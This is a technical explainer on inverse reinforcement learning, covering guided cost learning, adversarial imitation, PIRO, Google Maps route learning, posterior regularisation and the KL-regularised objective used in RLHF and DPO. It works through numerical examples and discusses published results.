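The accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on the sampler. Suppose the sampler picks the three hospital routes equally often. At the fitted weight of −0.834 per left turn, the importance weights are 3, 1.30 and 0.57. Their average is 1.62, the partition function computed by the backward pass. Now suppose the sampler takes the no-turn route in only 1% of trips and splits the rest evenly between the other two. The weights become 100, 0.88 and 0.38. The long-run average is still 1.62, but a batch of ten trips has a 90% chance of missing the no-turn route, and the estimate is then about 0.63. If the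 sampler instead follows the maximum-entropy probabilities, every weight is 1.62 and a single trip gives the exact answer.

The best sampler is therefore the policy that the current reward implies, which the learner doesn't have yet. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, trained the two together:

1. The robot runs the current policy and adds the resulting trajectories to its samples.
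2. The learner updates the reward, using the samples to estimate $Z$.
3. Reinforcement learning improves the policy under the new reward, with a bonus for entropy and a limit on how far the policy may move, measured by KL divergence.

The reward gradient has the usual form, with a weighted average in place of the exact expectation:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta r_\theta(\tau_i^{\text{demo}}) - \frac{\sum_j w_j \nabla_\theta r_\theta(\tau_j)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

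The samples come from several successive policies, so $q$ in the weights is the average of those policies' densities. With small batches, the team also had to include the demonstrations among the samples. Otherwise the objective often became unbounded, because the reward of the demonstrated motions can rise without limit if no sample lies near them to raise the estimate of $Z$ too.

They tested the method on a PR2, a two-armed research robot, using 25 to 30 demonstrations per task, which people gave by moving the robot's arm by hand. One task was to place a plate gently in a dish rack. A cost function the team wrote by hand for this task had produced an aggressive motion that cracked a plate. The other task was to pour almonds into a cup that the robot had to locate by camera. They compared the method with relative-entropy IRL, which used a fixed set of samples.

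| Task | Relative-entropy IRL | Guided cost learning, policy trained alongside the reward | New policy trained on the finished reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a plate | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

The robot never succeeded at pouring with a simpler reward that had no neural network, so that task needed the more flexible form. But as the last column shows, a policy trained from scratch on the finished reward did poorly at pouring, even though the policy trained alongside the reward usually succeeded. Finn and colleagues concluded that the learned reward explained the demonstrations only near the motions that the robot had sampled. They suggested keeping the policy and discarding the reward in such cases, which gives up the main advantage that IRL was supposed to have over cloning.

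### A discriminator with a reward inside it

Generative adversarial networks (GANs), a technique that researchers first used mostly for images, also train two models in alternation. A generator produces samples. A discriminator receives an equal mixture of real and generated samples and outputs the probability $D$ that each is real. If real samples have density $p$ and generated ones $q$, the discriminator's score is

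$$\sum_\tau \big[p(\tau)\log D(\tau) + q(\tau)\log(1 - D(\tau))\big].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $D(\tau)$ to zero gives $p/D = q/(1-D)$, so the ideal discriminator is $D^* = p/(p+q)$.

An ordinary GAN learns this ratio as a whole because its generator's density is unknown. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, considered generators whose density is easy to calculate, such as a policy that gives a probability for each action. Only $p$ then remains to be learned, and they gave it the maximum-entropy form:

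$$D_\theta(\tau) = \frac{\frac{1}{Z}e^{r_\theta(\tau)}}{\frac{1}{Z}e^{r_\theta(\tau)} + q(\tau)}.$$

In practice this is a small change to a standard classifier. The log-odds that a trajectory is real are

$$\log\frac{D_\theta(\tau)}{1 - D_\theta(\tau)} = r_\theta(\tau) - \log Z - \log q(\tau),$$

so a programmer subtracts $\log q$ from the reward network's output and lets the classifier learn $\log Z$ as a constant. When outcomes are uncertain, the environment's transition probabilities multiply both densities and cancel.

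Training this discriminator fits the reward by maximum likelihood. Raising the reward of a trajectory increases $\log D$ at rate $1 - D$ and decreases $\log(1 - D)$ at rate $D$. The gradient of the score is therefore

$$\sum_\tau p\,(1 - D_\theta)\nabla r_\theta - \sum_\tau q\,D_\theta \nabla r_\theta = \mathbb{E}_p[\nabla r_\theta] - \sum_\tau (p + q)\,D_\theta \nabla r_\theta.$$

The first term on the right is the average over the demonstrations. Substituting for $D_\theta$ in the second gives $\nabla r_\theta$ weighted by the model's probability $e^{r_\theta}/Z$ and by $(p+q)/(e^{r_\theta}/Z + q)$. Importance sampling gives the same term when half the samples are demonstrations and half come from the policy, as in guided cost learning. The same calculation for $Z$ shows that its best value satisfies $\sum_\tau (p+q)D_\theta = 1$, so the estimated probabilities add up to 1. The policy's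 loss also matches, since $\log(1-D_\theta) - \log D_\theta$ averaged over its own trajectories equals $\log Z$ minus its expected reward minus its entropy.

In the hospital example, if the driver follows the maximum-entropy probabilities of 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116 while the policy still picks routes equally often, the ideal discriminator gives 0.65, 0.45 and 0.26. Converting these to log-odds and adding $\log q$ gives −0.48, −1.32 and −2.15. Each left turn lowers the result by about 0.83, as the correct reward does. Once the policy has learned to match the driver, the discriminator gives 0.5 for every route, but adding the new $\log q$ produces the same three numbers, so the reward doesn't depend on how good the policy is.

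The paper also argues that adversarial training can outperform cloning even when cloning is possible. Suppose the driver passes a statue on the left half the time and on the right half the time, but the policy can represent only a single bell curve of steering angles. Maximum likelihood has to give both sides some probability, so the curve is centred on the statue. A policy trained to avoid implausible trajectories picks one side and loses the variety in the driver's behaviour. The proof does not show how often this matters, and the paper relies on earlier robotics results for that, with no experiments of its own.

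### Keeping only the policy

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) questioned the need to learn a reward when the goal is only to imitate. They described a policy by its occupancy measure, $\rho_\pi(s,a)$, which is the discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. They proved that maximum causal entropy IRL with an unrestricted reward, followed by reinforcement learning, returns a policy with the demonstrator's occupancy measure. The rewards are again multipliers, one for each state-action pair.

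As with feature averages, an exact match is a bad target when demonstrations are few, since it would forbid every turn that the driver happened not to make that month. Ho and Ermon therefore used a softer measure of difference, which a discriminator on single state-action pairs can supply. As *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (2021) sets out, the method solves

$$\min_\pi \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_\pi[\log(1 - D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi),$$

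where $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy and $\lambda$ sets the weight on entropy. (The published version swaps the labels, so its $D$ is the probability that the learner produced the pair.) Training alternates between them, as *Imitation Learning* (2021) describes. The learner collects trajectories, takes a gradient step on the discriminator, and then updates the policy using the discriminator's output as the reward. Ho and Ermon reported that it outperformed competing methods by a wide margin on complex simulated control tasks.

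The reward disappears as the policy comes to match the demonstrator. The ideal discriminator is $\rho_E/(\rho_E + \rho_\pi)$, where $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ are the occupancy measures of the demonstrator and the policy. When the two match, the discriminator outputs one half for every state-action pair they visit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the same end point. If $\log D$ is the reward, every action then earns −0.69, so all routes with the same number of steps are equally good, as they were under Ng and Russell's all-zero reward. The formula is undefined (zero divided by zero) on streets that neither the driver nor the learner uses, and a detour around a closed bridge may well consist of such streets.

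Stopping training early doesn't help much, because the discriminator's output measures the learner's remaining mistakes. It penalises left turns if the learner currently makes too many and rewards them if the learner makes too few. Finn and colleagues explain that the reward can't be recovered because this discriminator, unlike theirs, doesn't include the policy's density. Ho and Ermon never claimed that it could be, and *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) notes that they deliberately bypassed the reward and did not analyse it. Adversarial IRL, a later variant by Fu and colleagues, restructures the discriminator so that a usable reward can be recovered.

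### Smaller steps for the reward

Alternating methods can be unstable because they update the reward and the policy each against the current version of the other, which then changes. Even with perfect planning, too large a step can cause instability. In the hospital example, adding the gradient itself to the weight led smoothly to −0.834. Adding 20 times the gradient would send the weight from 0 to −10, then back to nearly 0, and it would not settle. Approximate policies and neural-network rewards make a safe step size much harder to find.

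Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, tried to guarantee that no reward update makes the demonstrations less probable. Let $J(\pi, r)$ be a policy's expected discounted reward plus its entropy. They show that, after an update from $r_{\text{old}}$ to $r_{\text{new}}$, the log-probability of the demonstrations satisfies

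$$\ell(r_{\text{new}}) \ge J(\pi_E, r_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}, r_{\text{new}}) - C \max_{s,a}|r_{\text{new}}(s,a) - r_{\text{old}}(s,a)|.$$

The two sides are equal when the reward doesn't change, so choosing the reward that maximises the right side cannot lower the left. The proof assumes the learner finds the exact best policy for each reward.

Taken literally, this guarantee permits no progress, because its right side is highest when the reward stays the same. If no reward changes by more than $\epsilon$, the difference between the two $J$ terms can grow by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The constant $C$ is larger than $2|A|/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, so the penalty always outweighs the gain. With four actions and $\gamma = 0.99$, the gain is at most $200\epsilon$ and the penalty exceeds $80{,}000\epsilon$. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that $C$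 is often too large. They mention that the bound may peak at the current reward, but leave this outside the scope of their paper.

Their practical algorithm, PIRO, keeps the idea and gives up the guarantee. It penalises the size of reward changes on sampled states and actions, and adjusts the penalty after each update to keep the changes near a target size. It also gives the policy several rounds of improvement before each reward update. The team tested it on nine simulated tasks, with one demonstration per task except for ten in the pen task. These are average scores over five runs on six of them:

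| Task | Expert | Behaviour cloning | Generative adversarial imitation | ML-IRL | PIRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,926 | 1,632 | 997 | 5,383 | 5,967 |
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 418 | 508 | 5,573 | 5,955 |
| Hopper | 3,633 | 1,034 | 3,536 | 3,316 | 3,362 |
| HalfCheetah | 12,266 | 221 | 1,299 | 11,873 | 12,587 |
| Ant in a medium maze | 26.9 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 9.4 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | 1,063 | 44 | −9 | −251 | 254 |

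PIRO had the best score among the learners on eight of the nine tasks. ML-IRL, an earlier method, also fits the reward by maximum likelihood without an adversarial game, but unlike PIRO it does not limit the size of reward changes. On most of the locomotion tasks, ML-IRL scored far above adversarial imitation, and PIRO scored 1% to 18% above ML-IRL. Dropping the adversarial game therefore seems to have mattered more there than restricting reward changes. The maze and pen tasks are better evidence for the restriction because ML-IRL failed at them, though PIRO still fell well short of the expert and its scores fluctuated in the mazes. Each PIRO iteration took 96 to 178 seconds, compared with 3 to 14 for adversarial imitation.

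### Routes for Google Maps

Road networks allow exact planning at sizes where a robot's state space would not. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applied IRL to a worldwide network with 200 million states, using 110 million recorded trips for training and 10 million for validation. The average driving trip covered 9.7 kilometres and about 100 road segments. The team divided the world into regions, trained a separate reward for each, and merged road segments where drivers had no choice of route. Training the final model took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor, with the work spread over many machines.

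A reward is more useful than a policy in this application. Which turn to take at a junction depends on the destination, so a complete policy table needs an entry for every combination of junction, turn and destination, while a reward table needs only one entry per turn. Google can compute the rewards in advance and run a fast route-search algorithm when a request arrives.

The planning method, receding-horizon inverse planning, combines a planner that needs little computation with one that needs more. It first finds the best route to the destination from every junction, then runs $H$ steps of the maximum-entropy backward pass, starting from the values of those routes. For the first $H$ steps, the resulting model chooses each turn with probability proportional to its exponentiated value. After that, it follows the best route. With $H = 0$ this is a form of maximum-margin planning, and with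 unlimited $H$ it is maximum-entropy IRL. With $H = 1$ it normalises one action at a time, like the action-based model in the Pittsburgh comparison. At junction A in the hospital example, $H = 1$ gives a left turn a probability of 0.303 instead of 0.384, because it leaves out the second way to finish from B.

A horizon of 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy with an unlimited horizon. The team suggested that drivers may weigh all the nearby options but only roughly estimate the rest of the trip. A finite horizon also avoids the infinite partition functions that loops can cause. These had produced sudden jumps in the training loss.

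The reported improvement of 16–24% is in the share of withheld trips whose predicted route exactly matched the real one. The baseline was the fastest route, with hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving worldwide, exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of 15.9%. For mopeds and scooters, they rose from 44.8% to 55.6%, a relative gain of about 24%, but this was measured only in nine test cities because worldwide data were unavailable. The overlap between predicted and real routes, a less strict measure, rose from 69.1% to 72.1% for driving worldwide.

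Most of the gain came from the form of the reward. These are the exact matches for driving in the nine test cities, where the baseline scored 42.7%:

| Reward model | Maximum entropy | Receding horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 45.2% | 45.5% |
| Neural network | 45.4% | 46.3% |
| Separate adjustment for every link in the road network | 49.2% | 49.3% |
| Neural network plus separate adjustments | 50.1% | 50.3% |

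The separate adjustments added about four percentage points, far more than the neural network or the new planner. Some of them corrected errors in the map. In Nottingham, for example, the data marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned a large positive reward that cancelled the mistake. Such corrections are useful for navigation but are weak evidence of what drivers prefer. The new planner's lead over the next-best method was 0.23 percentage points for driving ($p = 0.051$) and 0.18 for two-wheelers ($p = 0.122$). Neither difference meets the usual 5% threshold, although the paper describes both as statistically significant.

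Several other ideas failed. A standard eigenvector solver, which should have sped up the backward pass, was numerically unstable because the values shrink exponentially with distance from the destination. Solving the forward pass directly was faster only on networks of up to about 10,000 junctions. The team also rejected reranking the roughly five routes that Google Maps already suggests, because the route people took was often not among them. Rewards learned in one region predicted routes less well in others.

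Google recorded the demonstrations while people were using navigation, so many drivers were probably following a route the app had suggested. A reward fitted to those trips may partly reproduce the app's earlier advice, and more computing power won't fix that.

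## How does a learned reward constrain a generative model?

A route planner can use a learned reward directly because the map limits it to real roads. Nothing similar limits an image generator to plausible pictures. Almost every arrangement of pixels is noise, and a reward based only on whether a person has two arms would give high scores to many terrible pictures. For images and text, it makes more sense to start from a base model that already produces plausible outputs and use the reward to shift its probabilities.

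Posterior regularisation is one way to constrain a generative model with a learned reward. Ganchev, Graça and colleagues developed it in *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models* (2010) for models with hidden variables, such as the part of speech of each word in a sentence. It lets a designer require those variables to meet conditions on average, without making the model more complicated. In *Deep Generative Models with Learnable Knowledge Constraints* (2018), Hu, Yang and colleagues adapted it to image and text generators and learned part of the condition from data. They point out that judging an output is often easier than building a generator that produces a correct one.

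### Tilting the base model

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the base model gives to an output $x$, and let $f(x)$ be a score, with higher meaning better. Posterior regularisation looks for a new distribution $q$ that scores well but stays close to $p$. It minimises

$$D(q \,\|\, p) - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_q[f(x)],$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much divergence a point of score is worth. Writing out the divergence and collecting terms turns this into

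$$\sum_x q(x) \log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)\,e^{\alpha f(x)}} = D(q \,\|\, q^*) - \log Z,$$

with

$$q^*(x) = \frac{p(x)\, e^{\alpha f(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x p(x)\, e^{\alpha f(x)}.$$

Since $Z$ doesn't depend on $q$, the minimum is at $q = q^*$. We get $q^*$ by multiplying every base probability by $e^{\alpha f}$ and rescaling.

Suppose a generator has to draw a person waving with both arms. It draws no arms in half of its pictures, one arm in 30% and two arms in 20%, and the score is the number of arms. At $\alpha = 1$ the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which turn the probabilities into 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478. Dividing by their sum, 2.793, gives the constrained probabilities:

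| Arms drawn (score) | Base model | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.292 | 0.069 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.529 | 0.925 |
| Average score | 0.70 | 1.35 | 1.92 |
| Divergence from base (natural logarithms) | 0 | 0.32 | 1.29 |

Drawing two arms every time would give a higher average score than the constrained distribution, 2 instead of 1.35, but would diverge more from the unchanged generator. At $\alpha = 1$, the average score minus the divergence is 2 − 1.61 = 0.39 for always drawing two arms, 0.70 for the unchanged generator, and 1.35 − 0.32 = 1.03 for the constrained distribution.

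Instead of choosing $\alpha$, a designer can set a limit on the divergence. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that the distribution with the highest average score within the limit is unique and has the same form, with the limit determining $\alpha$. In this example, a limit of 0.5 gives an $\alpha$ of about 1.29.

### What a soft constraint can't do

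The constraint is soft. At $\alpha = 3$ the generator still draws armless people in 0.6% of its pictures, and no finite $\alpha$ reduces this to zero. Outputs with the same score also keep their relative probabilities. For example, if the generator drew two-armed people in coats twice as often as in T-shirts before the constraint was applied, it still does so afterward.

A hard constraint removes some outputs. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the example of a dialogue system that must never produce a curse word. Its target distribution gives zero probability to any text containing one and rescales the probabilities of all other texts by the same factor.

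Neither kind of constraint can produce something that the base model never produces. If $p(x)$ is zero, so is $p(x)\,e^{\alpha f(x)}$, however high the score. For example, if a generator never draws people from behind, adding 100 points to the score of such drawings won't change that. Text generators rarely give a probability of exactly zero, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the probability of a whole sequence can be extremely small. An answer with a probability of $10^{-30}$ under the base model needs an $\alpha f$ about 69 higher than every other answer's to come up half the time.

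### Constraints as rewards

Hu and colleagues noticed that posterior regularisation has the same form as two methods from reinforcement learning. One is KL-regularised policy search, which improves a policy while limiting how far it moves from the old one, and the other is maximum-entropy IRL. Their quantities correspond as follows:

| Posterior regularisation | KL-regularised policy search | Maximum-entropy IRL |
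|---|---|---|
| Base model $p$ | Old policy | Uniform distribution |
| Constraint $f$ | Given reward | Learned reward |
| Constrained distribution $q$ | New policy | Policy assumed to have produced the demonstrations |

The divergence of $q$ from a uniform distribution over $N$ outputs is $\log N - H(q)$, so keeping it small is the same as keeping the entropy high. In the hospital example, a base probability of one third for each route and a score of −0.834 per left turn again give probabilities of 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116. Maximum-entropy IRL is therefore posterior regularisation with a uniform base model. The bridge problem doesn't arise for text, since adding a given token has only one possible outcome.

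The correspondence is useful because earlier versions of posterior regularisation mostly required designers to write the whole constraint in advance. A designer may know that the arms in a generated picture should line up with those in a real photograph, but be unable to write a program that finds an arm among the pixels. If a constraint is a reward, IRL can learn the part the designer cannot write. The designer fixes the rule for comparing arms, and a neural network learns to find them. This gives a learned constraint $f_\phi$ with adjustable parameters $\phi$.

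### Learning the constraint

Hu and colleagues choose the parameters that make real examples most probable under the constrained distribution. The gradient is

$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\log q(x)] = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\nabla_\phi f_\phi(x)] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{q}[\nabla_\phi f_\phi(x)].$$

This is again the demonstrated average minus the expected one, multiplied by $\alpha$.

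Hu and colleagues estimate the average over $q$ by importance sampling from the base model, which gives each sample the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\alpha f(x)}}{p(x)} = e^{\alpha f(x)}.$$

The base probability cancels, so the method also works with generators that can't calculate a picture's probability. Guided cost learning, by contrast, needed the density of its sampling policy. If a batch of ten pictures contains five with no arms, three with one and two with two, the groups' total weights at $\alpha = 1$ are 5, 8.15 and 14.78. Dividing by their sum gives the correct probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529.

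Real batches rarely match the base probabilities exactly. Hu and colleagues note that the estimate is consistent but biased, so it becomes accurate with enough samples but is off on average with few. In a batch of one, the picture's weight divided by the total is always 1, so the estimated share of two-armed pictures averages 20%, the base model's figure, instead of 52.9%. A large $\alpha$ makes sampling harder. At $\alpha = 3$, a two-armed picture counts 403 times as much as an armless one, but a batch of ten has an 11% chance of containing no two-armed pictures. Hu and colleagues expected the base model to be a good sampler because the KL term keeps $q$ near it, and they reported that training had low variance in their experiments.

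### Why the model's own samples are not enough

The constraint needs a different training objective from $q$. With $q$ held fixed, training the constraint on the same objective would mean choosing the parameters $\phi$ that maximise $\mathbb{E}_q[f_\phi(x)]$, the average score of the model's own samples. This objective contains no real examples, and adding 10 points to every score would improve it without changing $q$.

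A constraint with a limited range of scores can't do that, but it still learns from the generator's flawed samples. Early in training, the generator draws many armless people. A constraint that fits those pictures learns to score armless people highly, which weakens the pressure on the generator to change. Hu and colleagues cite both the poor early samples and the generator's limited abilities as reasons to avoid this objective. The IRL gradient avoids the problem by raising the scores of real examples and lowering those of the model's samples until the two averages agree.

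What the IRL gradient learns still depends on the base model. If $f$ could take any form, the likelihood would be highest when $q$ matched the data exactly, which requires

$$\alpha f(x) = \log \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p(x)} + \text{constant}.$$

Suppose 5% of real photographs show no arms, 15% show one and 80% show two, because some people have their arms behind their backs. The ideal values of $\alpha f$ are then −2.30, −0.69 and 1.39, up to a constant. A different generator would need different values, and one that already matched the photographs would need the same value for every picture. The constraint is therefore a correction to a particular generator. A maximum-entropy reward fitted to the same photographs would still give these pictures different values, because its base distribution stays uniform. Fixing much of the constraint's structure in advance limits its dependence on the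 generator, but doesn't by itself guarantee that the learned part keeps its intended meaning.

### Updating the generator

After each constraint update, the algorithm moves the generator, with parameters $\theta$, towards $q$ while continuing to train it on its original loss. The form of the generator's update depends on whether the generator can calculate the probability of an output.

A text generator can, because it multiplies the probabilities of the tokens. Its update minimises

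$$D(q \,\|\, p_\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_q[\log p_\theta(x)] + \text{constant}.$$

This is ordinary maximum-likelihood training on the generator's own samples, with each sample weighted by $e^{\alpha f}$.

Many image generators can't calculate such probabilities. For them, Hu and colleagues reverse the divergence:

$$D(p_\theta \,\|\, q) = D(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta_t}) - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[f_\phi(x)] + \text{constant},$$

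where $\theta_t$ stands for the current parameters. The divergence between the new and current generators is zero when they are equal, and so is its gradient. The first step therefore just raises the average score. The computer can calculate this step by backpropagating from the score through the picture to the generator's parameters.

In both cases the updated generator becomes the next base model, so the constraint's effect can accumulate. In the arms example, three full updates at $\alpha = 1$, with a fixed constraint and no other loss, multiply the original probabilities by $e^{f}$ three times. The resulting probabilities are 0.006, 0.069 and 0.925, the same as after one update at $\alpha = 3$. Further updates would push the generator closer to drawing two arms every time. The KL term limits each update but not the total change, so the original loss has to keep the generator close to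 real data.

### Pictures of people in new poses

The image experiment tested a generator that takes a photograph of a person and a new pose, given as a set of body points, and draws the same person in that pose. Hu and colleagues took their examples from DeepFashion, a collection of clothing photographs. They trained the base model, a fairly standard network, to match the true picture's pixels and to fool a discriminator.

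The constraint compared body parts in the generated and true pictures. A parsing network labelled each pixel as head, leg and so on, and the score was higher when the labels agreed. The team trained the parser on a separate dataset, then froze it in one version and let it keep learning alongside the generator in the other. Annotators ranked the pictures from all three models in 200 test cases.

| Model | Structural similarity to the true picture | Ranked best |
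|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.676 | 3% |
| Fixed constraint | 0.679 | 12% |
| Learned constraint | 0.727 | 77% |

Structural similarity compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and identical pictures score 1. The fixed constraint barely changed the score, while the learned constraint raised it by 0.051. The human rankings are stronger evidence, since annotators preferred the learned version in 154 of the 200 cases even though ties counted against it.

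Hu and colleagues attribute the weak result of the fixed constraint partly to a mismatch between the parser's original training pictures and the fashion photographs. If so, adapting the parser to fashion photographs and then freezing it might have achieved much of the same gain, but they did not report that comparison. They also tested a variant that trained the parser adversarially on the generator's unweighted samples. It scored 0.716, achieving about four fifths of the full method's improvement over the base model, so the importance weights seem to have mattered less than letting the body-part constraint adapt.

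The theory also fits this generator poorly, because the generator produces exactly one picture for a given photograph and pose. Reweighting a single picture changes nothing, so $q$ equals $p$ whatever the score. A changed picture has zero probability under the old generator, so the divergence between the new and old generators is infinite. Only the practical rule of changing the generator so that its pictures score higher still applies. Unlike the formula for $q$, that rule can produce pictures that the base model never would.

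Earlier systems designed specifically for the task had similarity scores of 0.614, 0.747 and 0.762. Two of the three scored higher than the learned constraint, but Hu and colleagues warn that differences such as the choice of test pictures prevent a direct comparison. They also note that their generator was much simpler.

### Filling gaps in sentences

The second experiment used film reviews. The generator received a sentence with parts removed and had to write a complete sentence, filling each gap with any number of words. The base model had learned to copy the given words almost perfectly but tended to fill the gaps with short or repetitive text.

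Here the constraint was another text network, which estimated how probable the missing words were given the generated sentence. A generated sentence scored well if the network could recover the original words from it. Hu and colleagues specified only this task and learned all the network's parameters together with the generator.

| Model | Perplexity on test sentences | Judged best |
|---|---|---|
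| Base model | 30.30 | 19% |
| With an ordinary discriminator | 30.01 | 20% |
| Constraint fitted to the model's own samples | 31.27 | 15% |
| Constraint learned by the IRL gradient | 28.69 | 24% |

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 30 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely words each time. Learning the constraint by the IRL gradient lowered perplexity by about 5%. Fitting it to the model's own samples made the results worse than having no constraint, probably because the constraint learned to give high scores to bland sentences that said little about the missing words.

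For a template ending in "out of 10", the base model generated "10 out of 10", while the constrained model generated "I will give the movie 7 out of 10". Human preference for the constrained model's sentences was 24%, against 19% for the base model's, a much weaker preference than for pictures. Hu and colleagues don't give the number of sentences judged or the variation between training runs, so this result supports the method only modestly.

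### Fine-tuning language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the same formula. Developers ask people to compare pairs of answers, fit a reward model $r$ to their choices, and train the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where $x$ is now the prompt, $y$ is the answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model. Dividing by $-\beta$ gives the objective of posterior regularisation with $f = r$ and $\alpha = 1/\beta$. The best policy is therefore

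$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

If the three pictures were three answers to a prompt, setting $\beta$ to 1 would give the probabilities in the $\alpha = 1$ column of the earlier table, and setting it to one third would give those in the $\alpha = 3$ column. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the KL penalty as the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF as of 2026.

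In practice, a program estimates the divergence by averaging $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over answers sampled from the model. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, the reward usually comes at the end of the answer, while the penalty applies to each token.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, with the base model as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence, and the constrained model as the posterior. They argue that the KL term does more than stabilise training, because without it the best policy gives all its probability to the highest-scoring answers, often to a single one, even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration.

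They also say that their interpretation doesn't explain why average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence in earlier RLHF experiments. For small shifts, this relationship follows from the formula. If the score has variance $V$ under the base model, a small $\alpha$ raises the average score by about $\alpha V$ and causes a divergence $D$ of about $\alpha^2 V/2$, so the gain is about $\sqrt{2VD}$. In the arms example, $V$ is 0.61, and the approximation gives gains of 0.63 at $\alpha = 1$ and 1.25 at $\alpha = 3$, compared with true gains of 0.65 and 1.22.

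Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

For the two-armed picture at $\alpha = 1$, this gives $\log(0.529/0.2) + \log 2.793 = 2$, the original score. Estimating $Z(x)$ takes a lot of computation, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when people compare two answers. The method uses this cancellation to train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

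Although the solution has the same form, RLHF differs from the method of Hu and colleagues in several ways:

| | Hu and colleagues | RLHF with a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the score | Real pictures or sentences | People's comparisons of answers |
| Score during generator training | Keeps learning | Fixed |
| Base model | Changes after every update | Usually a frozen copy |
| Divergence in the generator's update | $D(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$, or $D(p_\theta \,\|\, q)$ without densities | $D(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ |

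*A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) describes the fixed reward model as part of the standard procedure. Fixing both the reward and the base model gives a single target distribution, so the constraint can't accumulate from one update to the next. According to Lambert, the frozen base model is most often a copy of the model after instruction tuning, but it can be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. Updating the frozen copy to such a checkpoint allows some accumulation again.

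Minimising the divergence $D(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$ makes a generator cover everything that the target $q$ makes probable, while minimising the reverse, $D(p_\theta \,\|\, q)$, as RLHF does, lets it ignore part of the target. Lambert describes experiments in which reinforcement learning caused substantially less forgetting of a model's old skills than supervised fine-tuning, although this difference between the divergences might suggest the opposite.

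### How close training gets to the target

The formula describes the best distribution, which a real network may be unable to represent. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the RLHF objective equals

$$\beta\big[\log Z - D(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)\big].$$

Among the policies that a network can represent, the best is therefore the one with the smallest divergence from $\pi^*$.

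Dymetman applies this to tasks where an answer either passes or fails, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the target approaches the base model with its wrong answers filtered out. If the base model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and wrong answers the remaining 0.5, the filtered model gives the correct ones 0.6 and 0.4. At a $\beta$ of 0.2, the target is correct 99.3% of the time and keeps the 3:2 ratio between the two correct answers. Without the KL term, any mixture of the two would be equally good.

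A network that can't represent this target may behave quite differently. One of Dymetman's examples has five possible answers, three of them correct. One policy is correct 93% of the time and keeps the correct answers in their original proportions. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives 88% of its probability to a single answer. When $\beta$ is below about 0.064, the less varied policy scores better on the objective. Dymetman argues that this explains why some models become more accurate on a single attempt but solve fewer problems over many attempts. The evidence is limited to theory and toy examples, so it shows a possible mechanism but not how much of the loss in large models it causes.

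Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, vary the strength of the constraint from prompt to prompt. They consider training a model to succeed at least once in $k$ attempts. The best policy still has the exponential form, but the reward for a correct answer is $k(1-p^*)^{k-1}$ instead of 1, where $p^*$ is the trained model's chance of success on a single attempt. With four attempts, the reward is 2.9 if that chance is 10% and only 0.004 if it is 90%. Training therefore concentrates on harder problems, but if the base model has no chance of solving a problem, the best policy behaves the same as the base model on it. They also note that some recent training methods for reasoning omit the KL penalty, in which case the formula no longer determines a single best policy.

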